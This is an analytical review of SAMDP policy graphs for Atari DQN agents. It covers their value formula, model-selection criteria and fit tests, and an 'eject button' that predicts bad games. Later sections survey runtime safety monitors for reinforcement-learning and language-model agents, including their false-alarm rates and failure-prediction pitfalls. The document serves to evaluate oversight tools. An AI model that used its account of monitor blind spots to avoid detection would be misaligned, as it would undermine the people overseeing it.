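Substituting the equation for B into the one for A gives V(A) = 11.92 + 0.267 · V(A), so V(A) is about 16.3 and V(B) about 19.2. The 11.92 is the average reward from two moves starting in A, and the 0.267 is the discounted probability of being back in A afterwards. *Value Iteration with Options and State Aggregation* (2015) puts rewards and transitions into a single matrix so that following one skill with another becomes a matrix multiplication. Squaring this example's matrix gives the same 11.92 and 0.267.

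All three Technion papers print the formula with a plus sign, as (I + γᵏP)⁻¹ r. In the example, this gives −3.4 for A and 13.5 for B. Cluster A cannot have a negative value when every reward in the model is positive. The reason for the error is clearer if one writes out the inverse as a series:

(I − G)⁻¹ r = r + Gr + G²r + G³r + …

The terms are the rewards from each successive move, and they are all added together. With a plus sign in the inverse, the signs alternate, so the formula subtracts the reward from every second move.

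In *Multiscale Markov Decision Problems*, Bouvrie and Maggioni (2012) print the formula with a minus sign. They also write the discounts as a matrix and multiply it entry by entry with the transition probabilities, which shows that every transition has its own discount. The notation γᵏP hides this because it looks like one number multiplying the whole matrix. The plus sign may have come from V = r + GV, where it is correct. The group very probably copied a misprint from paper to paper and did not make the error in their code, since the cluster values they plot are close to the DQN's.

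The other approximation is in the exponent of the discount. The group averages a skill's length and then raises γ to that average, whereas Sutton and colleagues compute the discount for each possible duration and then average the discounts. Suppose γ is 0.99 and a skill takes 10 steps half the time and 70 steps the other half. Its average length is 40, so the Technion discount is 0.669, while the average of 0.99¹⁰ and 0.99⁷⁰ is 0.700. Averaging the lengths first always gives future rewards too little weight, by about 4% here, and the error grows as the durations vary more. Averaging the discounts instead would avoid this error and need no extra data.

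One can also use the model to find the best exit from each cluster, the one with the highest R(i, j) + γ^k(i, j) · V(j). In the example, the best exit from A leads to B, and vice versa. An agent that always took those exits would never end the game, and its clusters would have values of 23.1 and 27.1 instead of 16.3 and 19.2. If the endings in the table are lost lives, however, the agent cannot choose to avoid them. The model counts losing a life as a "skill" only because of how it defines skills, and it doesn't show whether the agent could have avoided the loss.

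### Choosing among 77 models

The procedure has two settings, the number of clusters K and the window w. Zahavy and colleagues try all 77 combinations of K from 15 to 25 and w from 1 to 7. They chose this range for K because larger models were too cumbersome to analyse and smaller ones too simple, so it reflects what people can read more than anything about the games. K-means results also depend on the starting centres, so it can help to run it several times and keep the best result.

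To compare the candidates, the group uses four criteria.

**VMSE** compares the model's values with the DQN's. For each cluster, it takes the average of V over all the states in the cluster, and then computes

VMSE = ‖v_DQN − v_SAMDP‖ / ‖v_DQN‖

where each v is the list of values for all clusters and ‖·‖ is the length of a list as a vector. If the DQN's averages in the example were 17 for A and 19 for B, VMSE would be 0.03. With the misprinted formula it would be 0.83. The name stands for "value mean square error", although the formula is a ratio of two lengths and involves no mean.

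The two lists also measure slightly different things. The SAMDP value is the value on entering the cluster, while the DQN value is an average over the whole visit. Suppose a 40-step visit earns one point at its last step and nothing after that. The value on entry is 0.68, but the average over the visit is 0.83 because later states are closer to the reward. Even a perfect model of this cluster would therefore have a VMSE above zero.

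Ordinary K-means minimises **inertia**, the sum of squared distances from each state to the nearest cluster centre. Low inertia means compact clusters. Inertia falls as K rises and would be zero if every state had its own cluster.

**Entropy** measures how unpredictable the next cluster is:

e = −Σᵢ |Cᵢ| · Σⱼ P(i, j) · log P(i, j)

where |Cᵢ| is the number of states in cluster i. A cluster with a single exit contributes nothing. In natural logarithms, exits of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.33 per state and exits of 0.6 and 0.4 give 0.67. Low entropy favours clusters with few skills, and models with fewer clusters tend to do better because they leave fewer places to go.

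**The intensity factor** measures how long the agent stays in a cluster. Zahavy and colleagues (2017) divide the number of transitions that leave clusters by the number that stay inside, so smaller is better. Baram and colleagues and Ben Zrihem and colleagues use the inverse, so larger is better. Each transition is a single step of the game, so a 40-step visit has 39 transitions inside the cluster and one out. Its intensity factor is 0.026 under the first definition and 39 under the second.

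The inside-to-outside ratio and its inverse rank individual clusters the same way, as long as one sorts in the right direction. They can rank whole models differently if one adds up the ratios across clusters. Suppose one model has two clusters in which the agent stays 40 steps each time, and another has one cluster in which it stays 100 steps and one in which it stays 10. The inside-to-outside ratios add up to 78 for the first model and 108 for the second, so the second ranks higher. The inverse ratios, where lower is better, add up to 0.05 and 0.12, so the first ranks higher.

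Baram and colleagues plotted the criteria against each other for Breakout and found a trade-off between space and time. A small window gives compact clusters but complicated transitions, while a large window spreads the clusters out but keeps the agent inside them for longer. They appeal to the principle of minimum description length, under which the best model of some data is the one that compresses it most. However, they use inertia, entropy and the intensity factor as stand-ins for simplicity and do not calculate any description lengths.

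To choose one model, the group ranks the 77 candidates from best to worst on each of four criteria. It then checks the top entry of each ranking, then the top two, and so on, and selects the first candidate to appear in all four.

The rule picks the candidate whose worst rank is best. A model ranked 12th, 9th, 14th and 11th enters the intersection when the lists are 14 long, so it beats a model that ranks first on three criteria and 60th on the fourth, which enters only when they are 60 long. This avoids having to decide how many units of entropy are worth one unit of inertia. But the rule uses only ranks, so a trivial gap in VMSE between neighbouring candidates counts as much as a big one. VMSE is also the only criterion that compares the model with the agent's value estimates, while the other three reward tidy clusters and transitions. An analyst who cares mainly about accuracy might therefore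 want to give VMSE more weight.

The workshop paper did not use this rule. Ben Zrihem and colleagues fixed K at 20 and w at 2 and looked only at entropy, leaving the other measures for future work.

### A maze with a ball

A good selection rule can't make up for a bad description of the states. Zahavy and colleagues show this with their toy maze, where clusters based on position alone mixed the trip to the ball with the trip back. They fix this by representing the agent's position as (x, y) until it has the ball and as (2L − x, y) once it does, where L is the width of the maze.

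This reflects the return trip across the right-hand edge of the maze. In a maze 10 squares wide, the square at x = 3 stays at 3 on the way out and becomes 17 on the way back. The outbound and return routes no longer overlap, and the SAMDP's clusters match the agent's skills. Moves inside a cluster then show how a skill works, and moves between clusters show the overall plan.

A smaller version of the maze shows what goes wrong without the change. The agent starts at home, H, walks through a corridor, C, to the ball, picks it up and returns through C to H, where it gets one point and the game ends. Each leg takes 10 steps. If C is a single cluster, half the exits from it lead to the ball and half lead home, so the model gives each a probability of 0.5, even though the agent always goes to the ball first.

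The merged model no longer tracks whether the agent has the ball. In half the games simulated from it, the agent goes from H to C and straight back to H, collecting the point without fetching the ball. A quarter follow the real route, and the remaining quarter visit the ball more than once. The real agent's next move depends on where it was before C, so the merged states aren't Markovian.

Half the games in the merged model make no sense, but this hardly affects the value of H. At γ = 0.99, the true value is 0.68, because the point comes on the 40th step, and the merged model gives 0.70. The imaginary games that skip the ball finish early and the ones that fetch it repeatedly finish late, so the two errors nearly cancel. An analyst who checked only the value of H would find little wrong with the model.

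Zahavy et al. and Baram et al. both acknowledge that an SAMDP need not be Markovian. This matters for planning because, as Sutton et al. explain, a planner that merges states generally isn't guaranteed to get the value it planned for, even when its model is correct. A planner that uses skills but keeps the original states does have that guarantee if its model is correct.

One way around the problem is to build the small model from individual states. Bouvrie and Maggioni look for bottlenecks (single states that connect larger regions) and use only these as the states of the compressed model. The regions between them provide the skills. The result is again a proper MDP because every skill starts from one exact state. This is hard to do for a recorded Atari game because the agent rarely passes through exactly the same state twice, but the single exit point on the Breakout map suggests that approximate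 bottlenecks exist.

In the maze, someone who knew about the ball had to write the right coordinates. The Technion group instead relies on the DQN, claiming that it learns suitable ones by itself. But a DQN only has to tell states apart when their action values differ. In the corridor it would have to separate the two trips, because the agent must go right on one and left on the other. It could still merge two states that require the same move now but lead to different clusters later.

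To check whether the exits from a cluster depend on where the agent came from, one can group the recorded visits to that cluster by the previous cluster and compare the exits. In the corridor, visits from H would always lead to the ball and visits from the ball would always lead to H, which would reveal the error. If the average visit lasts 20 steps, 120,000 states contain about 6,000 visits, or an average of 300 for each of 20 clusters, which is enough to detect large differences. One could split a cluster in two if its exits clearly depend on the previous cluster.

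### The graphs for Breakout and Pacman

Ben Zrihem and colleagues draw the finished SAMDP on top of the t-SNE map, with the dots coloured by V. Each cluster appears as the average of its screens, placed at the average position of its dots. Lines between clusters represent skills. Each line has a bold end marking its direction and a number beside it giving its probability. The group also tried standard graph layout methods, including one that treats the lines as springs, but found that the average positions gave a clearer picture.

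An average screen quickly summarizes what the states in a cluster have in common. A brick present in half of the states appears at half brightness, and a ball that is always in the same area leaves a visible smudge. But averaging hides how the positions of objects are related. If the ball is on the left in half of the states and on the right in the other half, with the paddle always beneath it, the average shows two faint balls and a wide faint paddle, so a viewer can't tell that the paddle follows the ball.

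In the workshop paper's Breakout graph, cluster 10 has one main exit, and its average screen shows the agent digging the tunnel on the left. Clusters 6 and 16 have more exits and confusing average screens, which Ben Zrihem and colleagues interpret as a less well-defined skill. The Breakout graph by Baram and colleagues shows the digging in the transitions between clusters 11, 12, 14 and 4. Each run of the algorithm numbers its clusters arbitrarily, so cluster 4 in one graph is unrelated to cluster 4 in another or on the hand-drawn map.

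The interpretation of clusters 6 and 16 is plausible, but a mixture of unrelated situations would look the same. If K-means had put two phases of play into cluster 6, the phases would lead to different clusters and the average of their screens would be blurry, even if the agent followed a clear skill in each. Sorting the visits by previous cluster, as in the corridor, would help to distinguish the two explanations. Rerunning the clustering with a larger K would also help, since a mixture should split into clusters with fewer exits each.

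The Pacman graph in the workshop paper shows where in the maze the agent is, such as the north-west in cluster 19 and the south-east in cluster 9. Clusters 0 and 2 have more exits and less distinct average screens, like clusters 6 and 16 in Breakout. Zahavy and colleagues take the small number of transitions in their own Pacman graph as a sign that the agent spends long periods in well-defined areas, which fits the fixed order in which it collects the bonus bricks.

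The small number of arrows is weaker evidence than it looks, because the method was likely to produce a sparse graph. With a cut-off of 0.1, no cluster can have more than ten exits, however erratic the agent is. The time window also suppresses quick changes of cluster, and successive states tend to be neighbours on the map, so the agent mostly moves between adjacent clusters. Comparing the number of exits before the cut-off with that of an untrained network would be a useful control here too.

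For Breakout, Zahavy and colleagues report that the algorithm found most of the policy's hierarchy and that its clusters agree with the hand-drawn ones. They judged the agreement visually. Every recorded state belongs to one of the algorithm's clusters and may also lie inside a hand-drawn one, so they could have measured the agreement by counting the states that each pair of clusters shares. These counts would also show which hand-drawn clusters the algorithm split or merged, and whether the emulator-bug states got their own cluster.

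## How well the semi-aggregated MDP fits the agent

A graph can be easy to read and still describe the agent badly, so the Technion group tested its SAMDPs against the recordings. It compared the chosen model with models built from random clusters, and the model's values with the DQN's. It also checked whether episodes scored higher when the agent made the moves that were best under the model, and used the model to predict which games would go badly. Baram et al. and Zahavy et al. give numbers only for the random clusters and the predictions. They show the other results as plots and describe them in phrases such as "very similar" and "clearly seen".

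### Random clusters

The group built 10,000 SAMDPs from randomly clustered states and scored them on VMSE, inertia, entropy and the intensity factor. None scored better than the chosen model on any of these measures, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.0001.

Random clusters are a weak baseline. K-means reduces inertia, so it was bound to do better on that criterion. Entropy and the intensity factor favour clusters in which the agent stays for a while. Consecutive frames usually lie close together on the map, so almost any sensible division of the map would do better than random labels on these two measures. With 20 clusters and an independent random label for each state, the agent changes cluster at 19 out of 20 steps on average.

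Only the VMSE comparison with random clusters had an uncertain outcome. Each random cluster would contain states from throughout the game, so the DQN's average value would be nearly the same in all of them, and the SAMDP would predict roughly the average value everywhere. Random clusters could therefore score well on VMSE if the DQN's values were accurate. But each exit from a random cluster has a probability of about 0.05, and the group normally deletes transitions below 0.1. If it applied this rule to the random models, it deleted nearly all their transitions, which may be why they lost on VMSE too. Neither paper describes how the group drew the random clusters or whether it applied the rule to them.

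A harder test would compare the model with baselines that also keep consecutive frames together. These could be random stretches of the recording as long as the agent's average visit to a cluster, or the same clustering run on maps of the raw pixels or of an untrained DQN's activations. If the model fit the agent better than these baselines, that would show that the trained network's activations contribute something to it.

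### Agreement with the DQN's values

For the VMSE test, the group plotted the SAMDP's value for each cluster next to the DQN's average value in that cluster. Zahavy and colleagues call the two very similar and conclude that the model fits the data well. Ben Zrihem and colleagues had already drawn the same conclusion from their plots for Breakout and Pacman. None of the three papers reports a numerical VMSE.

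Agreement between the SAMDP's values and the DQN's is some evidence that the model fits, because the SAMDP computes its values from recorded rewards and transitions, not from the DQN's estimates. However, the DQN's value estimate V was also one of the three numbers used for clustering, which tends to increase the agreement. If the DQN's estimates obey the Bellman equation along the recorded games, the SAMDP's value equation differs mainly in using a single value for the next cluster, wherever the agent came from. The resulting error is small if the agent always enters that cluster at about the same V, and clustering by V makes this more likely.

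In the extreme case, one could ignore the t-SNE map and cluster states by V alone, into 20 narrow bands. The SAMDP would probably reproduce the DQN's values very well. But a single band could contain both full and nearly cleared Space Invaders screens, so a reader would learn almost nothing about the phases of play from the graph. One check is to leave V out of the clustering and measure how much VMSE rises.

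VMSE also makes errors look small, because it divides by the size of the values rather than how much they vary. Suppose 20 clusters have DQN values spread evenly between 17 and 23, the range Mnih and colleagues plotted for part of a Breakout game. A model that gave every cluster the value 20 would have a VMSE of only 0.09, although it doesn't distinguish between clusters. A correlation coefficient or the share of variance explained would reveal this.

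Zahavy and colleagues compare the model with the DQN's value estimates because the true value function is unknown. But the recordings contain every reward, so one could estimate that function by adding up the discounted, clipped rewards after each state and averaging them by cluster.

VMSE measures how closely the semi-aggregated MDP agrees with the DQN's value estimates, which can be wrong. Training takes the maximum over several noisy estimates, which tends to push values up. If the DQN's values were all 20% too high, a model that predicted the real rewards perfectly would have a VMSE of 0.17, while a model with the same bias as the DQN would have a VMSE of zero. VMSE is therefore useful for interpreting the network but less useful for judging how well the model predicts the game.

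### Greedy moves and episode reward

An SAMDP's greedy policy takes the exit from each cluster that is best according to the model. If the model is right, episodes in which the agent happens to follow this policy more often should score higher. To test this, the researchers computed how often the agent took the greedy exit from each cluster in each episode, and correlated this share with the episode's total reward. The correlation was positive for most clusters.

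With 20 clusters, about half would have a positive correlation by chance. If the clusters were independent, chance alone would make 15 or more positive about 2% of the time. But they aren't independent, because they come from the same episodes, and the group doesn't report how many were positive.

A positive correlation can also arise when the agent plays the same way in every game. In the two-cluster example used earlier to compute cluster values, the agent takes the greedy exit from A to B nine times out of ten, and otherwise the game ends. A game that ends on the agent's first visit to A has a greedy share of zero and a low score, while one that ends on the tenth visit has a share of 0.9 and a much higher score. The correlation is positive because longer games have both a higher greedy share and a higher score.

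The group also estimated one transition matrix, T⁺, from the k episodes with the highest reward and another, T⁻, from the k episodes with the lowest. The greedy policy correlated more strongly with T⁺ than with T⁻ for the values of k the group tried. In the 2017 version, Zahavy and colleagues computed the greedy policy from one part of the data and the two matrices from another. This is an improvement because otherwise a few lucky episodes could determine both which exits look best and which episodes count as good.

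Splitting the data does not remove the effect of game length, however, because bad episodes in the test set also end early. One could control for this by leaving out the transitions that end a game or by comparing episodes of similar length. Shuffling the rewards among the episodes many times and repeating the comparison would show how large a gap between T⁺ and T⁻ chance alone produces. Testing whether the greedy policy is better would require running an agent that follows it and counting the points. The SAMDP alone isn't enough for this, because it contains no joystick moves.

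### Checks that are missing

None of these tests measures how well the model predicts sequences of moves, although readers use the arrows for exactly that. If the next cluster depends only on the current one, the probability of going from i to j in two moves is

P²(i, j) = Σₘ P(i, m) · P(m, j)

where m runs over the clusters in between. One can count how often the agent really went from i to j in two moves and compare. In the small maze with the corridor, this check would at once expose the merged model's imaginary trips straight back home, which the value of home hardly reveals.

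The Atari recordings have enough data for this comparison. With about 300 visits per cluster, an observed probability near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.03, so a gap of 0.1 would be easy to detect. The comparison should use the probabilities from before the 0.1 cut-off, because deleted transitions would otherwise show up as errors. Some mismatch would be unsurprising, since an SAMDP need not be Markovian. Readers could judge how far ahead to trust the graph from the size of the mismatch after two, three or four moves.

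Another check is to build the model from some episodes and compute the probability it assigns to the moves between clusters in others. A useful baseline ignores the current cluster and always predicts the next one from overall frequencies. Ben Zrihem and colleagues mention "likelihood based" criteria in their abstract but don't report any likelihoods. Entropy is closely related, since low entropy means that the model's training data is easy to predict, but it doesn't measure how well the model predicts new games.

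### The eject button

Baram and colleagues took the idea for their last experiment from shared autonomy, in which a human operator takes over from a machine at critical moments. They used the SAMDP to detect when a game was going badly, so that someone could press an "eject" button.

Zahavy and colleagues recorded 100 training episodes and 60 test episodes and built an SAMDP from the training set. Keeping the same clusters, they then re-estimated the model from the k best training episodes, which gave the transition matrix T⁺, and from the k worst, which gave T⁻. During a test episode, they assigned each state to the nearest cluster and computed how probable the agent's moves were under each matrix. They ejected as soon as the moves were more probable under T⁻.

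Suppose every cluster has two exits, and the agent takes the first one 80% of the time in good episodes and 60% of the time in bad ones. If the agent takes the second exit on its first move, that move has probability 0.2 under T⁺ and 0.4 under T⁻, so the rule stops the episode immediately. If the agent takes the first exit twice and then the second, the sequence has probability 0.128 under T⁺ and 0.144 under T⁻, so the rule stops this episode too. The rule stops any episode in which the agent uses the second exit in its first three moves, which happens in 49% of good episodes.

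The rule triggers the button so readily because it acts on the slightest balance of evidence and checks again after every move. Requiring the moves to be 20 times as probable under T⁻ as under T⁺ would fix this. If good episodes follow T⁺, at most 5% of them would ever reach that ratio, however long they last. A single rare move can also trigger the button, because a move that occurs in the worst training episodes but in none of the best has a probability of zero under T⁺. Adding a small number to every count avoids this, but neither paper mentions doing so.

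The published results are average scores. The last two columns of the table are arithmetic from those averages.

| Game | All 60 test episodes | Episodes not ejected | Fewest ejections possible | Average of ejected episodes if there were 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 293 | 400 | 16 | 186 |
| Seaquest | 5,641 | 6,780 | 11 | 4,502 |
| Pacman | 230 | 241 | 3 | 219 |

The experiment measures how well the SAMDP predicts low scores. Baram and colleagues call the differences of 36%, 20% and 4.7% a "performance gain", but the agent played no better with the button than without it. The second average is higher because it leaves out the episodes that the rule ejected.

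Neither paper reports how many episodes the rule ejected, so one can't tell how good the prediction was. In Breakout, the published average is 293 points over all 60 episodes and 400 over those the rule kept. Scores in these games can't be negative, so the rule must have ejected at least 16 episodes. The averages fit a rule that ejected 20 episodes averaging 79 points, which would make it excellent at finding bad games. They also fit a rule that ejected 45 episodes averaging 257 points, which would mean it discarded two-thirds of all the points the agent scored.

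A rule that ejected at random would leave the average about the same, so the Breakout result probably reflects some ability to recognise bad games. The 11-point difference in Pacman could easily be noise, since the papers don't report how much the scores vary. They also don't report k or when the rule fired. A rule that fires just as the agent loses its last life could be very accurate, but it would be too late for an operator to save the game.

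According to *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026), a paper on monitoring robots, such a rule should raise few false alarms on successful runs and detect failures early. The Technion group could have reported both measures because it scored all 60 test episodes in full. Here, a false alarm would be an ejected episode that ended with a good score.

Supporting the claim of better performance also requires someone to take over from the agent. Zahavy and colleagues suggest a human operator or another AI agent but tried neither. Whoever takes over starts from a position the agent has already spoiled, and using experts takes up their time. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark in which an agent has to learn when to act alone and when to ask a simulated expert for help. The agent doesn't meet an expert during training, and it is tested in situations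 that differ from those it trained in.

### Later monitors for reinforcement learning agents

The closest successor to the eject button is the safety monitor in *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023, revised 2024). It also monitors a DQN and groups its states, but it doesn't use t-SNE or the hidden layer. Two states share a group if, for every action, dividing the action value by a constant d and rounding up gives the same whole number. With d = 0.2, action values of 1.13 and 1.17 count as equal, but 1.21 counts as different. This separates states that have the same V but different values for the other actions, whereas the SAMDP relies on the t-SNE map to separate them.

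At each step, the monitor lists which groups the episode has visited so far. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, turns this list into a probability that the episode will end in a safety violation. The monitor raises an alarm when the upper end of the 95% confidence interval passes 50%. The researchers let every episode continue after an alarm, so they could count the false ones. They trained the monitors on 2,200 to 4,000 episodes and tested each on 1,000 more:

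| Task | Violation | Violations predicted | False alarms | Average warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole: balance a pole on a cart | Cart leaves the track's safe range | 99 of 99 | 11 | 104 steps |
| Mountain-Car: drive out of a valley | Car crosses the left border | 132 of 132 | 2 | 74 steps |
| Highway Driving: overtake in traffic | Collision | 40 of 59 | 46 | 3 steps |

The first two results are very good, with false-alarm rates of 1% and 0.2%. The driving monitor has a false-alarm rate of only 4.8%, but collisions are rare, so fewer than half of its alarms are correct. It also misses a third of the collisions and gives little time to react to the rest. The reported recall of 96.6% after ten steps is weighted by class size, so a monitor that labeled every episode safe would score 94.1%.

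Waiting for more certainty reduces false alarms. If the lower end of the interval has to pass 50%, the monitor raises no false alarms on Cart-Pole, but the average alarm comes at step 57 instead of 41. The result also depends on d, which has to suit each task. The researchers chose d partly by how early and accurately the monitor worked during operation, so it may perform somewhat worse on new episodes.

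SMARLA is harder for a person to interpret than an SAMDP because it needed 136 groups for Highway Driving, 1,659 for Cart-Pole and 13,171 for Mountain-Car, and its random forest ignores the order in which the agent visits them. The tasks are also simpler than Atari games, with states of 2 to 15 numbers. But the monitor needs only action values, so one could run it on the Technion group's DQNs and see whether the map and the clusters predict bad games better than it does.

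Robots that learn from images and instructions raise the same problem on a larger scale, and recent monitors for them do not use graphs of abstract states. *ReAP* (2026) compares seven monitors on real tasks by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. Guessing scores 0.5. Its own method scores 0.71 for folding cloth, 0.80 for picking cubes and 0.90 for stacking plates.

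### The same idea for language-model agents

Graphs of abstract states are being used again, this time to monitor agents built on large language models, which carry out tasks by calling software tools. *ProbGuard* (2025) describes each situation with yes-or-no facts that people choose for the domain, such as whether a stove is on, and learns the transition probabilities between situations. *SafetyDrift* (2026) uses such probabilities to look up how likely a safety violation is within a given number of steps, and intervenes when that likelihood exceeds a threshold. The look-up takes less than a microsecond.

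An SAMDP could support the same calculation. In the two-cluster example, the game ends within three moves with a probability of 51% from A and 68% from B. This forecast uses the transition probabilities over several moves, so its accuracy is limited by how well the model fits multi-step sequences.

*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the eject button. Its graph has a starting state and one state for each kind of action the agent takes. This gives 7 to 43 states across twelve datasets, about as many as an SAMDP has. One signal the paper analyses is how surprising a run is under transition probabilities from successful runs and under those from failed runs. The difference between the two is the Technion group's likelihood ratio, averaged per step. Cho and colleagues add one to every transition count, so no move has zero probability.

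Predicting failure from the states a run passes through achieved a reported AUROC of up to 0.94. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, argue that such figures can mislead. In their example, an agent attempts two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that uses only each task's failure rate, and no information about the individual run, has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs but 0.50 within either task. Its scores identify the harder task but don't help anyone decide whether to stop a particular run.

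In their data, more than 99.93% of the comparisons behind the overall AUROC were between different tasks or different models. Within a task, monitors that watched only the early part of a run scored between 0.50 and 0.55. When they replayed the runs under a fixed computing budget, stopping early helped only when the AUROC within a task reached about 0.84 to 0.93. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) stops and restarts unpromising programming runs, and it counts both the failing runs that restarting rescues and the runs that fail only because the monitor aborted them. An operator would need the second count to decide whether a monitor does more good than harm.

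In the Technion experiment, all 60 test episodes for a game are attempts by the same agent at the same task, so an AUROC would be a fair summary, without the problem of mixed tasks. One could rank the episodes by their likelihood ratio after the first minute of play and compute how often a low-scoring episode ranks as riskier than a high-scoring one. Repeating this at later points would show how early the SAMDP can predict a low score, and the result would not depend on the eject rule's threshold.

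## Later methods that summarise a policy as a graph

The SAMDP was an early attempt to draw a trained agent's play as a graph. Other groups have since built such graphs, and their methods differ mainly in the rule for merging game states into one node. The Technion group merged states that were close together on a t-SNE map and had similar values. Later methods merge states according to the agent's action, the contents of its memory, the appearance of the screen, or facts that a person chose in advance.

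### When two states can count as one

Reinforcement learning researchers were merging states, mainly to speed up learning and planning, long before they wanted to explain agents. The loosest common criterion allows two states to merge if the same action is best in both. A player who takes the group's action still plays optimally, but planning with the merged states can go wrong. Suppose a player must choose between two doors. The left door gives 1 point and leads to an empty room, while the right door gives nothing but leads to a room with 10 points at the far end. Walking forward is as good as any move in the empty room and the best move in the other, so the criterion allows the two rooms to merge. In the merged model, both doors lead to the same room, so the left door looks better because of its extra point.

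A stricter criterion merges two states only if every action has the same value in both. It keeps the two rooms apart, since walking forward has value 10 in one and 0 in the other. Planning in the merged model then finds the best way to play the original game and its correct value. The merged model can still misrepresent what happens next. For example, two states that lead to 10 points, one through a tunnel and the other through a fight, can share a node, and the graph then shows two exits where each state has only one.

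Under bisimulation, the strictest criterion, two states merge only if each action has the same expected reward in both and the same probability of leading to each group. The merged model is then a proper MDP, and it correctly predicts rewards and moves between groups for any sequence of actions. However, the model can be very large. In Breakout, two boards that differ by even one brick can't be merged, because that brick is worth points later, and the game's 108 bricks allow more than 10³² patterns.

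| Two states merge if they have | What the merged model gets right | What it can get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The same best action | The moves of a player who copies the group's action | Values and plans |
| The same value for every action | The best play and its value | Which states follow |
| The same rewards and transitions (bisimulation) | Rewards and moves between groups for any actions | Nothing, but it may merge very few states |

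To describe a trained agent, one can replace the best action and its value with the agent's own choice and value estimate. Bisimulation also has a weaker version for this purpose, which compares rewards and transitions only under the actions the agent takes. A graph that meets this condition gives correct probabilities for any number of moves ahead, which readers of a policy graph need when they follow the arrows.

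Exact matches are rare, so practical methods accept near matches. In *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, Abel (2020) says a good abstraction should preserve nearly optimal behaviour, be efficient to construct, and make planning or learning faster. He studies approximate groupings whose loss in value is bounded. If the action values within each group differ by at most ε, the merged model's values are wrong by at most ε/(1 − γ). A player who acts on those values loses at most 2/(1 − γ) times that error, or 2ε/(1 − γ)².

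At the DQN's discount factor of 0.99, this limit is 20,000ε. If the merged states' action values differ by 0.01, the limit on the loss is 200, although no clipped return can exceed 100. The differences must be below 0.00005 to guarantee a loss of less than 1. Typical losses are surely much smaller than this worst-case limit, but at this discount factor the merged policy still has to be tested.

Closeness on a t-SNE map meets none of these criteria. Identical activation vectors would guarantee identical action values, but t-SNE distorts distances, and an SAMDP cluster contains thousands of states with different vectors. Adding V as an extra coordinate groups states whose best actions have similar values, but the values of their other actions can still differ. The recordings contain every action value, so one could measure how much these values vary within each cluster, but the Technion papers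 don't report this.

SAMDP clusters are bound to mix actions, though, because an agent stays in each one for many steps, and in any phase of Breakout it has to move the paddle both ways. Separating clusters by action would split each phase into fragments, and the graph would lose the short horizon that skills provide.

### Splitting by action and by value

In *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Topin and Veloso (2019) instead use Abstract Policy Graphs, in which the agent takes a single action in each node. Citing a 2006 overview by Li, Walsh and Littman, they note that earlier work on merging states aims to help an agent learn. They only want to describe an agent that has finished learning, so they build a Markov chain, which has transition probabilities but no choice of actions.

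The algorithm needs the agent's policy, its value function, a set of recorded transitions, and a description of each state as yes-or-no features. It discards transitions in which the agent would now act differently and sorts the rest by action. Within each group, it computes how much each feature matters for V:

importance = (average V without the feature − average V with it) · √(p₀ p₁)

Here p₀ is the share of states without the feature and p₁ is the share with it. The algorithm finds the group and feature with the largest absolute importance and splits that group in two by that feature. It stops when no importance exceeds a threshold ε. Each arrow's probability is the share of transitions from its starting group that lead to the group it points to.

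Every split uses a named feature, so each node, unlike an SAMDP cluster, comes with a description, such as "the agent has items 2 and 3, and makes item 1".

The test domain, PrereqWorld, models a small factory. In the paper's four-item example, the agent has to make item 1, which uses up items 3 and 4, and making item 3 uses up an item 4. Item 2 is not needed. Every step except the last has a reward of -1, and there is no discounting. The best plan is to make items 4, 3, 4 and 1 in that order.

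The agent makes item 4 at two different stages, with V = −3 at the start and V = −1 once it has item 3. If the two stages are equally common, having item 3 has an importance of 2 × 0.5 = 1, and any other mixture gives less. Topin and Veloso set ε to 1 because they treat importance as the expected change in V when a feature flips. But the square root is at most 0.5, so importance is at most half that change. Taken literally, their rule never splits the two stages, and half the arrows from "make item 4" lead straight to "make item 1". The graph then contains a route that skips a necessary step, as happened with the merged corridor in the toy maze. A threshold of 0.9 would separate the stages whenever they are about equally common.

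The published results are much better than this example suggests, so the program may have used a different cut-off or left out the square root. On instances with 15 items and 32,768 states, the graph correctly classified features as important or unimportant more than 93% of the time when the algorithm had seen a tenth of the states, and 98.7% of the time when it had seen four-fifths. Topin and Veloso also used the graph to predict the agent's action several steps ahead. These predictions were consistently correct when the domain was deterministic. When ingredients sometimes survived by chance, predictions further ahead were gradually less accurate. As the domain grew from 32 states to more than a billion, the number of nodes grew more slowly than the number of items.

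Topin and Veloso tested predictions several steps ahead, which the SAMDP papers did not do. They could compare these predictions with exact answers because they knew the domain completely. Their policies came from exact planning rather than a neural network, so the test doesn't show how well the method works with a network's inaccurate values.

For Atari, someone would first have to provide the yes-or-no features. The console's 1,024 memory bits would technically work, but a node described as "bit 513 is on" would not help a reader understand the policy. The byte labels that Anand and colleagues extracted for 22 games would be a better start. Even then, an agent that changes its action several times a second would move between nodes just as often, so the graph would be hard to follow over a whole game.

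### State machines from recurrent agents

Unlike a DQN, a recurrent network receives one frame at a time and keeps a vector of numbers as its memory between steps. In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) turned such networks into finite-state machines. Each machine has a fixed list of states, an action for each state, and a table giving the next state for each state and observation.

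They first trained an agent with a memory of 32 numbers for each of six Atari games. They then trained two small networks, one for the memory and one for the features of the current frame, to compress their input into a code with entries of −1, 0 or 1 and to reconstruct the input from that code. After inserting both into the agent, they trained the combined network further, where necessary, to match the original agent's action probabilities. Each distinct memory code that came up in play became a state, and each distinct frame code became an observation symbol.

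The last step merges states that give the same actions from then on for any observations in the table. This resembles bisimulation, but it applies to the agent's memory and not to the game. Two moments can share a state even if the game is in completely different situations, as long as the agent's later responses are compatible. The best-scoring machine for each game came out as follows:

| Game | Agent's score | Machine's score | States before merging | States after | Observation symbols after |
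|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373 | 3 | 10 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
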